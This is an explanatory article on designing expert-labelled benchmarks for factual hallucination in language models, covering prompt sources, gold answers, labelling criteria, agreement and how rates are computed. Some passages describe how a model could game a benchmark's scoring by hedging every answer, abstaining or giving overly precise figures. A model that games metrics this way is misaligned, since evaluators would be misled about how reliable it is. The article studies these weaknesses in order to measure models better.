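# Building expert-labelled benchmarks for factual hallucination: choosing prompts, setting gold answers and measuring annotator agreement

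## What these benchmarks contain and why they need experts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent text whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, though researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers. A hallucination benchmark is a test set for measuring how often models hallucinate, or for checking tools meant to detect hallucinations. Some benchmarks cover general knowledge, while others cover a single field, such as medicine, election law or religious scholarship. Most readers cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one in these fields, so the people building the benchmark need experts who can.

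### Two kinds of benchmark

Builders use the word "benchmark" for two different things. The first is a set of prompts with gold answers. A prompt is the question or request a tester gives the model, and a gold answer is the answer the benchmark treats as correct, including any variants or range it accepts. A tester can use the set on any model, including future ones, by running the prompts, comparing the responses with the gold answers and counting the errors.

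The other is a set of responses that models have already written, with people's labels for them. A label is a verdict on a response or part of it, such as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". Labelled responses show how often particular models went wrong. They also serve as the answer key for testing hallucination detectors, programs that flag false statements. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) makes much the same distinction between "evaluation" benchmarks for models and "detection" benchmarks for detectors.

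Most detectors have to work without the gold answer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a test suite for them, covers three families: detectors that compare several answers to the same question, detectors that use the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, and detectors that read the model's internal states. Some tests provide the gold answer. In one track of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a public contest, entrants predict the label from the question, the gold answer, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. In both settings, a detector's score is unreliable if the labels are wrong.

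The first kind of benchmark is easy to turn into the second. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which is to take an existing prompt set, have a model answer it, and use a program to label each response by comparing it with the gold answer. They instead had a human annotator label 900 responses from three small open models to 300 questions from three well-known sets. Error rates varied more between the question sets (about 30% to 72.3%) than between the models (38.0% to 51.0%).

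An error rate from a labelled set therefore applies only to the models and prompts in that set. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, each with a verified gold answer, one model response and a label. Annotators found hallucinations in 1,789 of the responses, or 44.7%. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct wrote all 4,000 responses, so this rate describes only that model, but the questions and gold answers can be reused to test others.

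Sometimes builders deliberately raise the share of hallucinated responses in a benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+. With limited annotator time, its builders selected the responses that shared the least wording with the gold answers, which raised the proportion of hallucinations to about 35%. This is a sensible use of annotators' time for testing detectors, but it means that the set's prevalence, the true share of items that contain a hallucination, doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

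### One question, from prompt to final label

Kousar and Hu (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, built DoseBench, a set of questions about adult doses of two over-the-counter painkillers, ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). In the 230-question version, 145 questions come from Reddit posts. One prompt in the benchmark asks whether it is safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, for a total of 4,000 mg.

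The gold answer is NO. DoseBench annotators label each prompt YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS by applying the dosing rules on US product labels. This prompt is easy to get wrong because 4,000 mg is a commonly quoted daily maximum for adults, but a single dose is normally limited to 1,000 mg.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly answered YES, with a stated confidence of nine out of ten. Its response gave the reason that the daily maximum is typically 4,000 mg and two doses of 2,000 mg stay within it. It also advised people with liver problems to consult a professional first. When the prompt was about 1,500 mg at once, however, the same model answered NO and cited the 1,000 mg limit. The response about 2,000 mg contains several claims, or single statements that someone can check. The claim about the daily maximum is roughly right and the advice about livers is sensible, but the claim that answers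 the question is false.

DoseBench marks this response wrong based only on its one-word decision. For 48.2% of the 114 questions whose gold answer was NO, GPT-4o-mini usually answered YES.

This invented example shows how the same response would pass through a labelling project. Two first-pass annotators, who label responses before anyone reviews disagreements, read it separately. The first looks up the daily maximum, finds 4,000 mg, and labels the response "not hallucinated". The second also checks the size of each dose and labels the response "hallucinated". This disagreement lowers their raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. An adjudicator, who gives a further verdict on disputed items, then reads the product label and sides with the second annotator, so "hallucinated" becomes the final label.

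In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two senior pharmacists judged whether AI reviews of 213 prescriptions contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance, and a deputy chief pharmacist resolved their disagreements.

GPT-4o-mini could also have abstained, which means saying that it did not know or declining to answer. An abstention doesn't help the user, but it asserts nothing false, and a benchmark that counts it as a wrong answer hides a large difference between models. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, counted the two separately in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and left 1.0% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36.1% wrongly and left 35.0% unattempted. An automated grader, a language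 model that labels responses in place of a person, classified the responses.

### A short history

TruthfulQA, from 2021, collected questions that prompt models to repeat common misconceptions. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the test had leaked into models' training data, that it no longer separated good models from bad ones, and that some of its gold answers were wrong. HaluEval followed in 2023 with machine-generated and human-annotated examples of hallucination in question answering, dialogue and summarisation. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one short answer each; the best model Wei and colleagues tested got 42.7% right. Later work moved into particular fields. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) introduced RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines, which pharmacists rewrote until each had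 exactly one correct answer. Bekhouche and colleagues compare their own set with six other Arabic or multilingual ones, all from 2025 or 2026, including one in which specialists in Islamic studies check quotations from the Qur'an and hadith. DoseBench and MDHJudgments both appeared in 2026. For MDHJudgments, described in *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) gathered labels for 541 chatbot responses about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. That set has no gold answers, so its annotators had to rely on their own knowledge or find evidence.

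### Why experts are needed

A careful layperson could set the gold answer for paracetamol, because the rule is on the packet. Other questions require a choice between sources that disagree. *User Beware*, a case series on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, compared six AI tools' recommendations with the primary literature and then with Lexicomp, a commercial drug reference. Claude's recommendations matched the literature 69.3% of the time and Lexicomp 27.7% of the time. It fell from joint second place to fifth, while Copilot scored 69.3% on both. A benchmark builder without clinical training has no good basis for deciding which source a prescriber should follow.

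Experts also know what a good answer in their field looks like, and standard measures can badly misjudge answer quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, encountered this problem in a case study at Berkeley. They assembled 64 questions on voting procedure and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions and supplied the answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and a board-certified physician supplied plausible diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, answered the same questions.

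An automated evaluation program scored both sets of answers on a dozen measures. The main one, the Total Hallucination Score, starts from the number of factual-looking claims per 100 words. It then subtracts the number of references to real-world evidence and two counts of phrases that mark a text as fiction. A higher score should mean a greater risk of hallucination. Neither the practitioner, the physician nor the model had any reason to call an answer fictional, so the last two counts were zero throughout and the score came down to claims minus references. For medicine, the formula gives these totals:

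| Questions | Answers from | Factual-looking claims per 100 words | References to evidence | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Political practitioner | 10.71 | 1.54 | 9.18 |
| Voting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.60 | 0.57 | 11.03 |
| Medicine | Physician | 14.93 | 0.00 | 14.93 |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.19 |

The human expert scored as safer than the model on voting, but the physician scored as more than four times as risky as the model on medicine. When Norman and colleagues later asked about the missing references, the physician explained that doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients and, when pressed, gave "med school" as the source.

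The result fairly clearly comes from the formula, which doesn't measure whether claims are true. A doctor who makes three correct claims in twenty words has a density of 15 per 100 words, whereas a chatbot that makes five claims in a hundred words has a density of 5. The chatbot can lower its score further by mentioning a treatment guideline, whether or not the guideline supports what it wrote. Hedges such as "it's possible you have" don't lower the physician's score, even though Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers only statements without qualifying language.

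The study's 64 questions are enough to show that a measure does not track truth in medicine, since one clear failure establishes that. The study cannot show how often GPT-3.5 hallucinated, because it reports no expert verdicts on whether the model's answers were true. It also cannot separate the habits of a profession from those of an individual, because it had only one physician and one practitioner.

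Norman and colleagues conclude more broadly that experts must take part from the start of building a dataset, which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The expert joined earlier on the voting questions, where the scores looked sensible, but practitioners in that field also tend to cite their sources, and this alone could explain the difference. A second medical set, with a physician writing the questions and clear instructions about sources, would have been a fairer test. The instructions might matter more than when the expert joins.

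Norman and colleagues also argue that the cost of expert labelling is modest when spread over the many teams and years that benefit from it. They concede that medical, legal and scientific consultants commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour, and that one specialist's work rarely carries over even to a neighbouring field. But they say these sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a model and paying the engineers. They add that model weights soon go out of date and companies seldom share them, whereas any number of teams can use the same expert answers on every new generation of models until the underlying science or law changes.

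Prompts and gold answers can be reused to test new models, though openly shared questions can end up in training data, as TruthfulQA's did. Labelled responses are harder to reuse, since a new model writes new responses and somebody has to read them. The hourly rate for experts may be lower than people who object to the cost assume. Cecil and Freedman recruited general practitioners as adjudicators at $130 an hour and fact-checkers at $30.

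A medical qualification doesn't guarantee good labels either. Among Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators, the medical experts caught only 12% of the errors marked in the reference labels that included the medical adjudicators' verdicts. Students in medical training caught 22%, and AI researchers 37%. This is probably because the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for every response, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew. The groups worked on different items, so the ranking is rough, but all three missed most of the errors.

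## Defining a hallucination so that experts label it alike

Two annotators can agree about every fact in a response and still label it differently. If a chatbot gives the right dose of a drug but the wrong year for its approval, one annotator may pass the answer because the error wouldn't harm a patient, while the other fails it because part of it is false. More expertise won't resolve this disagreement, so the benchmark's builder has to decide what counts as a hallucination and write it down before labelling starts. The guideline must cover what annotators compare a response with, how much text gets a single label, and how to label hedged guesses, half-right answers and other awkward cases.

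### Two criteria under one name

A response fails on factual correctness only if it says something false. It fails on reference faithfulness if it says anything the supplied reference does not support, even if that claim is true. The reference can be a short gold answer or a longer document, such as a patient's notes. The two criteria are easy to confuse because annotators use the label "hallucinated" for both kinds of failure.

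Valjakka and colleagues express both as formulas. Call the reference R and a single claim in the response c. "R ⊨ c" means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, "R ⊭ c" means that it doesn't, and "R ⊨ ¬c" means that it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 stands for "hallucinated":

> y_faith = 1 if the response contains any claim c with R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise
>
> y_fact = 1 if the response contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim c that is false, and 0 otherwise

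A reference that never mentions a claim doesn't support it, but doesn't contradict it either. Suppose the question is how much paracetamol a healthy adult can normally take at once, and the gold answer is 1,000 mg. Four invented responses cover the cases that Valjakka and colleagues work through:

| Response | What the gold answer establishes | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,000 mg." | Supports the only claim | 0 | 0 |
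| "1,000 mg. Americans call the drug ibuprofen." | Supports the dose; nothing on the name, which is false | 1 | 1 |
| "2,000 mg." | Contradicts the only claim | 1 | 1 |
| "1,000 mg. Americans call the drug acetaminophen." | Supports the dose; nothing on the name, which is true | 1 | 0 |

The labels differ only in the last row, where a correct response adds something true that the gold answer leaves out.

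The formulas can also fail a correct response when the gold answer is wrong, even when the criterion is factual correctness. If a builder had mistakenly entered 2,000 mg, the response "1,000 mg" would contradict the reference and fail under both criteria.

The choice of criterion depends on the task. A doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's notes assumes that everything in it came from the notes, so an addition is a defect even if it is true. Valjakka and colleagues accept reference faithfulness for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. Reference faithfulness makes much less sense for a question with a short gold answer, because an answer such as "1,000 mg" isn't meant to list every true statement about paracetamol.

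### What the wrong criterion does to labels

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters on their 900 question-answer pairs, which a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness. A second annotator labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed on 271, giving a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

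Seven automated graders then labelled all 900 pairs under each of three prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, they were to flag any claim that the gold answer did not support, using no outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt included a warning that "absent" does not mean "contradicted" and a short decision tree. The extended prompt added branches for cases such as gold answers that give the matter as unknown. The ranges below show each grader's kappa with the human labels across the three models that wrote the answers.

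| Grader | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt | Extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.67–0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.65–0.76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 0.45–0.56 |
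| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 0.19–0.38 |

GPT-5.4's lowest score came on answers by Mistral-7B. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human annotator had passed. With the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two prompts. It had probably been accepting true additions even under the faithfulness prompt, which made its labels more useful here but means it wasn't following that prompt strictly.

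The prompts for GPT-5.4 differed in layout as well as criterion, so its improvement can't be attributed to the criterion alone. Valjakka and colleagues separated the two only for GPT-5-mini, by writing a short and a structured version of each prompt. Over all 900 pairs, kappa was 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual-correctness versions. Changing the criterion therefore affected kappa more than adding structure, which raised it by 0.03 under factual correctness and lowered it by 0.10 under faithfulness. The criterion probably explains GPT-5.4's improvement too, but nobody has tested the two factors separately for that model. The extended prompt did not consistently improve any grader's results.

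Clear instructions were not enough for the weakest grader, Llama-3-8B. All seven graders had passed a check with six simple examples of the rules, but under the factual-correctness prompt Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether harmless additions caused the false alarms. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut 140 answers that both annotators had passed down to the words that answered the question. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened versions. Average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the remaining 138 answers in their original form and 32 after the cuts. For example, it flagged an answer that correctly placed the River Yarra in Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but passed the shortened version.

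Additions clearly explain much of the problem, and may explain more than the drop suggests. The checkers judged only whether the answer itself had survived, so some of the 32 could still have contained extra material. The human labels may also be wrong. Another supposed false alarm was an answer about painted Greek and Roman statues, which mentioned "a technique called 'flesh-toning'". This claim is specific and checkable, and if there was no such technique, GPT-5-mini was right to flag the answer and both annotators were wrong to pass it. The team did not log how often annotators consulted outside sources.

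Valjakka and colleagues list other limits. The questions were all in English with short gold answers, three fairly small models wrote the responses, and the main comparison relied on one person's labels, without adjudication. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. Among complete answers, the three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of those with up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of those with 96 or more. Responses to clinical or legal questions are often far longer than that. Nobody labelled the set for reference faithfulness, so the study can't show how well the graders did the task the faithfulness prompt gave them.

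### How much text gets one label

Annotators can label a whole response, a section, a sentence, a claim or a span (the exact words that are wrong). The choice can greatly change a model's apparent error rate. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with three claims then has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³) of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with thirty claims has a 45.5% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰). Labelling by response therefore makes the model look nearly eight times worse when it writes the longer answer, even though its error rate per claim is still 2%.

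Both figures are useful. A reader of the long answer has a 45.5% chance of seeing something false. But response labels alone can't show which of two models is more accurate per claim if one writes much longer answers.

To label claims, annotators must agree on where one claim stops and the next begins. "Adults can take 1,000 mg up to four times a day" contains a single dose and a frequency, and implies a daily total, so one annotator may count one claim and another three. The builder can avoid this by splitting each response into claims once and giving every annotator the same list. Labelling whole sentences takes less work because their boundaries are obvious, though a long sentence can mix true and false claims.

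For many expert benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is for the annotator to give one verdict per response and mark any false span, so that an adjudicator can see exactly what the annotator objected to. Labelling smaller units doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues point out that someone checking claims one at a time still needs to know whether an unsupported but true claim is a failure.

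### A real guideline and its debatable rules

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) contains 827 Arabic questions and human labels for the responses of 17 models. Its annotation guideline has eight short rules. Annotators mark a "factual hallucination" when an answer contradicts verified sources, or when the model makes up a fact in reply to an unanswerable question. They mark a "faithfulness hallucination" when the model has misread the question, though most other work uses "faithfulness" in a different sense. They accept a clumsily worded response if it contains the correct answer, and they also accept "I don't know".

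The guideline also separates a "hallucination", which is a wrong answer given confidently, from an "error", which is the same wrong answer given with doubt. This is reasonable because a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but possibly 2,000 mg" has at least been warned. But a model could bring its hallucination rate close to zero by putting "possibly" in front of every answer, and patients would still read the wrong numbers.

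Annotators would also have to judge tone. In the DoseBench response discussed earlier, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the daily maximum is "typically" 4,000 mg. Two pharmacists could easily disagree about whether "typically" is a hedge or just how people talk about doses.

Other teams grade hedged answers differently. In Valjakka and colleagues' decision tree, the grader checks whether the core answer conflicts with the gold answer before considering uncertainty, so "possibly Lyon" as the capital of France would probably fail. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) are more lenient in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall. They tell their grader to record "not attempted" when a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then offers two names, one of them right. It would be better to record doubt in a separate field and judge any answer the model offers as if it were unhedged.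 The builder can then report hallucination rates with and without hedged answers, and labellers don't have to decide whether hedged answers count.

Alansari and Luqman's rule about popular beliefs is harder to defend. They tell annotators to mark a factual hallucination if an answer contains wording such as "many people believe". They may want to catch answers that repeat a myth by attributing it to others. Taken literally, though, the rule also marks "Many people believe in vampires, but they don't exist" as a hallucination, even though that sentence is true and corrects the myth. Annotators should instead ask whether the answer endorses the belief.

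The most important rule covers partly correct answers. If the main answer is right but a detail is wrong, HalluScore's annotators label the response "no hallucination" and copy out the false words. Valjakka and colleagues fail such answers, giving "Paris, founded in 1887" as an example. The two projects' error rates therefore measure different things.

The rule for partial hallucinations makes only a modest difference in HalluScore. Claude Opus 4 had a factual hallucination rate of 33.01% and a partial rate of 0.03. The partial rate must be a fraction (3%), because 0.03% of 827 responses would be a quarter of one response. Counting partial hallucinations as failures would raise Claude Opus 4's rate to about 36% and GPT-5's from 25.15% to about 26%. But Alansari and Luqman asked every model to answer briefly, and Claude Opus 4 averaged fewer than 25 words. In a benchmark of page-long medical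 answers, many more responses would be mostly right but wrong in a detail, so the rule could determine the result.

### Omissions, invented citations and severity

An omission can be more dangerous than a false statement. An answer that gives the single-dose limit for paracetamol but not the daily limit contains nothing untrue, yet could lead someone to take too much. HalluScore's rules don't cover omissions. Valjakka and colleagues don't count an incomplete answer as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific falsehood. That fits the definition, but clinicians will want to fail a dangerous answer, and some will tick "hallucinated" if the form has nowhere else to record the problem. A separate box for harmful omissions prevents this. The guideline should also show when an omission becomes a falsehood. For example, "side effects include nausea" may be incomplete,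 but "the only side effect is nausea" is wrong.

A citation can be wrong in at least two ways: the work may not exist, or it may not support the sentence. A response that cites an invented article should fail on factual correctness even if its advice is sound, because titles, authors and years are specific details that someone can check. A real article that doesn't support the sentence takes longer to catch, because the annotator has to read it. The guideline must specify whether annotators have to do this. Otherwise the diligent ones will find more hallucinations than their colleagues, and the difference will look like a disagreement about medicine or law. It also helps to record "does not exist" and "exists but does not support the claim" as separate faults.

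The last decision in writing the definition is how to handle severity. Valjakka and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no label cannot capture it, because a wrong approval year and a tenfold overdose get the same mark. Some builders put a severity threshold in the definition. Artificial Analysis, which runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Jackson and colleagues' test, also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a "material hallucination", even if it meets every other requirement. This suits a law firm deciding whether it can use a document. In a benchmark that measures truth, though, annotators would have to agree on what is "material" before they could agree on anything else. It is safer to have them decide first whether a claim is false and then rate the harm on a separate scale, with an example for each level.

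### What a hallucination rate is divided by

Even with identical labels, two teams can publish very different hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues' grader sorts responses into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with c = 500, p = 20, i = 180 and a = 300:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
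| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 100 × 320 / 1,000 = 32 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 180 / 500 = 36% |
| Wrong answers among all responses | i / (c + p + i + a) | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 180 / 700 = 25.7% |

A headline could report any of the last three rows as the model's hallucination rate. HalluScore's rates are percentages of all responses. AA-Omniscience's rate excludes correct answers, so 36% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 36% of the time, and otherwise abstained or was partly right. It does not mean that 36% of all its responses were wrong.

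The Omniscience Index is meant to discourage guessing. On a test scored by accuracy alone, guessing can only raise a model's score, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. The Index adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A guess with probability q of being right therefore gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above one half. Jackson and colleagues also suggest a penalty of half a point, which would lower that threshold to one third. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and score 0 on the Index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models in their first results, from 2025.

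The rules for partly correct answers also affect these numbers, and the grader's instructions apply them inconsistently. Under those instructions, "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the gold answer is 28 million dollars, because it gives too much detail, yet "100.2 million" is correct when the gold answer is 100 million. Moving an answer from "correct" to "partly correct" lowers accuracy but enlarges the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a model that gives needlessly precise figures appears to hallucinate less. Contradictory examples would confuse human annotators just as easily, because people learn a guideline largely from its examples.

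Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy and renaming the Index "Net Score". The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The question sets differ, but removing easy questions lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is real and probably larger than it looks.

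The lowest hallucination rates are 4%, which Artificial Analysis reports for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2's rate follows roughly from its other two scores. If it got 79% of questions right and its Net Score was 67, it got about 12% wrong, which is around 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. The invented model in the table was wrong on 18% of all questions, 1.5 times as many as Claude Fable 5.2, but has a much lower hallucination rate.

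A very small model can do well on this measure by abstaining. In earlier scores on the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. By the formula, it must have abstained or been partly right on about 99% of the questions it didn't get fully correct. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

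## Choosing prompts that test knowledge and reasoning

Error rates depend heavily on the prompts, as Valjakka and colleagues found with their three question sets. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 chatbot responses, but in 60.0% of those about maths and numbers. A builder should therefore decide which uses the score has to represent before collecting prompts.

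### From intended use to topic quotas

A one-sentence description of the field the benchmark covers is enough to start with. For example, "questions that adults ask about over-the-counter painkillers" rules out children's doses and most of what a prescriber would ask. The builder then divides the field into topics and decides how many prompts to include for each.

Benchmark builders choose topics for different reasons. Jackson and colleagues chose AA-Omniscience's six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages, and divided them into 42 topics. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, picked five scientific fields partly because they could find experts in them. Their results don't cover other sciences. For a medical benchmark, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, took questions from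 17 of 25 American specialty board exams. They then used a language model to tag each question by body system and found that the set covered all 11.

The number of prompts per topic can be proportional to usage or equal across topics. Ren and colleagues grouped similar queries and chose prompts in proportion to each group's size, so a group with 2,062 of about 25,600 conversations got 32 of the benchmark's 400 prompts. The overall hallucination rate then reflects what people ask, but a rare topic may get only a handful of prompts. Equal quotas give every topic a usable score, but the unweighted average of those scores no longer reflects usage.

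A builder can set equal quotas for each topic and weight the results afterwards by each topic's share of real questions. Suppose a painkiller benchmark has 200 prompts each on doses, drug interactions and overdoses, while real questions split 60%, 30% and 10%. If a model's error rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, the plain average is 23.3%, but the weighted rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 16%. The overdose score is still based on 200 prompts, which is sensible for a rare but dangerous topic.

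### Where prompts come from

Benchmark builders who start from real queries usually change them a great deal. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 factual questions that models answer from memory. The team started with questions that interested many users, then selected the least common topics, because popular topics tend to be easy. They also required a Wikipedia page to support every answer, so that the fact had probably appeared in the models' training data. They kept only questions that five open models all got wrong, and three people checked each one.

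The result reflects users' interests but not how often they ask about each topic. The Wikipedia rule is a bigger problem for a specialised benchmark because it excludes facts that appear only in package inserts, court filings or hospital protocols.

Li and colleagues started with over 50,000 questions that researchers had typed into Scopus AI, a research assistant from the publisher Elsevier. They used a language model to discard questions that were incomplete, incorrect or not in English, and then had GPT-4o rewrite the rest to protect privacy. The final set has 488 questions. Discarding "incorrect" questions probably removed some from confused users, who may be the most likely to receive a false answer.

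Ren and colleagues kept users' own wording but narrowed the range of conversations. From one million chats recorded in 2023, they selected English ones with exactly two questions and two responses. They then removed unsafe content, very short or long queries, and groups of chats that mostly involved stories or code, which left about 2.6% of the chats. Within each remaining group, they took the conversations closest to the average, so unusual requests were unlikely to be included.

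People can also write prompts from scratch, which is the easiest way to cover topics that users rarely raise. The instructions they receive largely determine what they write. Alansari and Luqman recruited native Arabic speakers through crowdsourcing and asked for prompts about common false beliefs, names, numbers and rare facts, as well as unanswerable questions. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they make errors much more common than in ordinary use. Experts also introduce bias through their wording, because a cardiologist asks about a heart drug in clinical terms, while a patient may leave out the dose, misspell the drug and mention a neighbour's advice.

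One advantage of exam questions is that professional bodies have already edited them. Zuo and colleagues collected 37,543 questions, mostly from American exams, and cut them to 4,460. Because the questions were public, the researchers had language models reword them and add plausible wrong options, giving ten options for each text-only question. Licensed physicians then reviewed the results. But the multiple-choice format is a weakness for measuring hallucination, because chatbot users don't supply a list of options that includes the right answer, and a model that picks a letter has little opportunity to invent anything.

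Finally, a language model can write questions from authoritative documents. For AA-Omniscience, an automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote questions, filtered them for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and revised them. Jackson and colleagues give four examples of its revisions:

| Problem | First draft | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" | Added the court (the Privy Council) and the year (2020) |
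| Relies on the source text | "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" | Asked which JavaScript error type results from using the delete operator on super.prop |
| Ambiguous | How much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a copper price of 70 cents per pound | Removed the question |
| Relies on the source text | The exact date when someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation | Removed the question |

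Remoteness of damage limits the losses that someone who breaks a contract must pay for. The first draft has many correct answers, including the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. The revised version has only one, but it tests whether a model can identify a case from its court and year, while a lawyer more often needs to apply the rule to a client's losses. The agent removed the ambiguity by making the question narrower, and human editors can easily do the same.

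Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour related models, and that many of their sources come from English-speaking countries. Model-generated prompts still need expert review. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write patients' questions based on 994 myths about cancer. Physicians reviewed 888 of the questions and rejected 303, or 34%. Some of the rejected questions lacked details that affected the answer, such as the patient's age. In others, the proposed correction conflicted with the patient's current treatment, for example by suggesting alternatives to surgery for someone having surgery on doctors' advice.

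For most specialised benchmarks, I'd draw prompts from more than one source. Real queries are the best guide to topics and phrasing, and prompts from experts or documents can cover what those queries miss. The builder should record where each prompt came from and report scores by source, since a model that does well on exam questions but badly on patients' questions isn't ready for patients to use.

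### Six kinds of prompt

Each topic should include several kinds of prompt, because models fail in different ways. The examples below cover six kinds. The first two come from Cheng and colleagues, the false premise from Zhu and colleagues, and the unanswerable prompt from Bang and colleagues. The calculation is invented. The last example uses two versions of a kidney formula that Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) discusses in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*. Some of the wording is simplified.

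| Kind | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | What is the boiling point of triphosgene, in °C? | 206, with 203–206 accepted |
| Multi-step inference | In which month of 2017 did European regulators give orphan status to the drug that DrugBank lists as DB11978? | October |
| Calculation | A child weighing 18 kg needs 15 mg/kg of a drug. How many millilitres of a 120 mg/5 ml syrup is that? | 11.25 |
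| False premise | Friends say doctors won't treat my mother's lymphoma because it is advanced. What should we expect? | Advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable |
| Unanswerable | Tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. | There is no known animal of that name |
| Outdated guidance | What is this patient's kidney function by the 2021 CKD-EPI equation? | The 2021 result, not the 2009 one |

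Builders need a measure of rarity to choose rare facts. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bands by how central they were in the network of links between pages, then drew 500 pages from each band. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on the obscure pages. But links are a poor guide to how often a pharmacist meets a fact, so in a specialised field it is probably better to have experts rate how often they meet each one.

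Some multi-step prompts mainly test whether a model can recall several facts in sequence. Cheng and colleagues made their prompts harder by replacing a name with a description, so that "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". In law and medicine, reasoning more often means applying a rule to someone's circumstances, so benchmarks for those fields need prompts that require this kind of reasoning.

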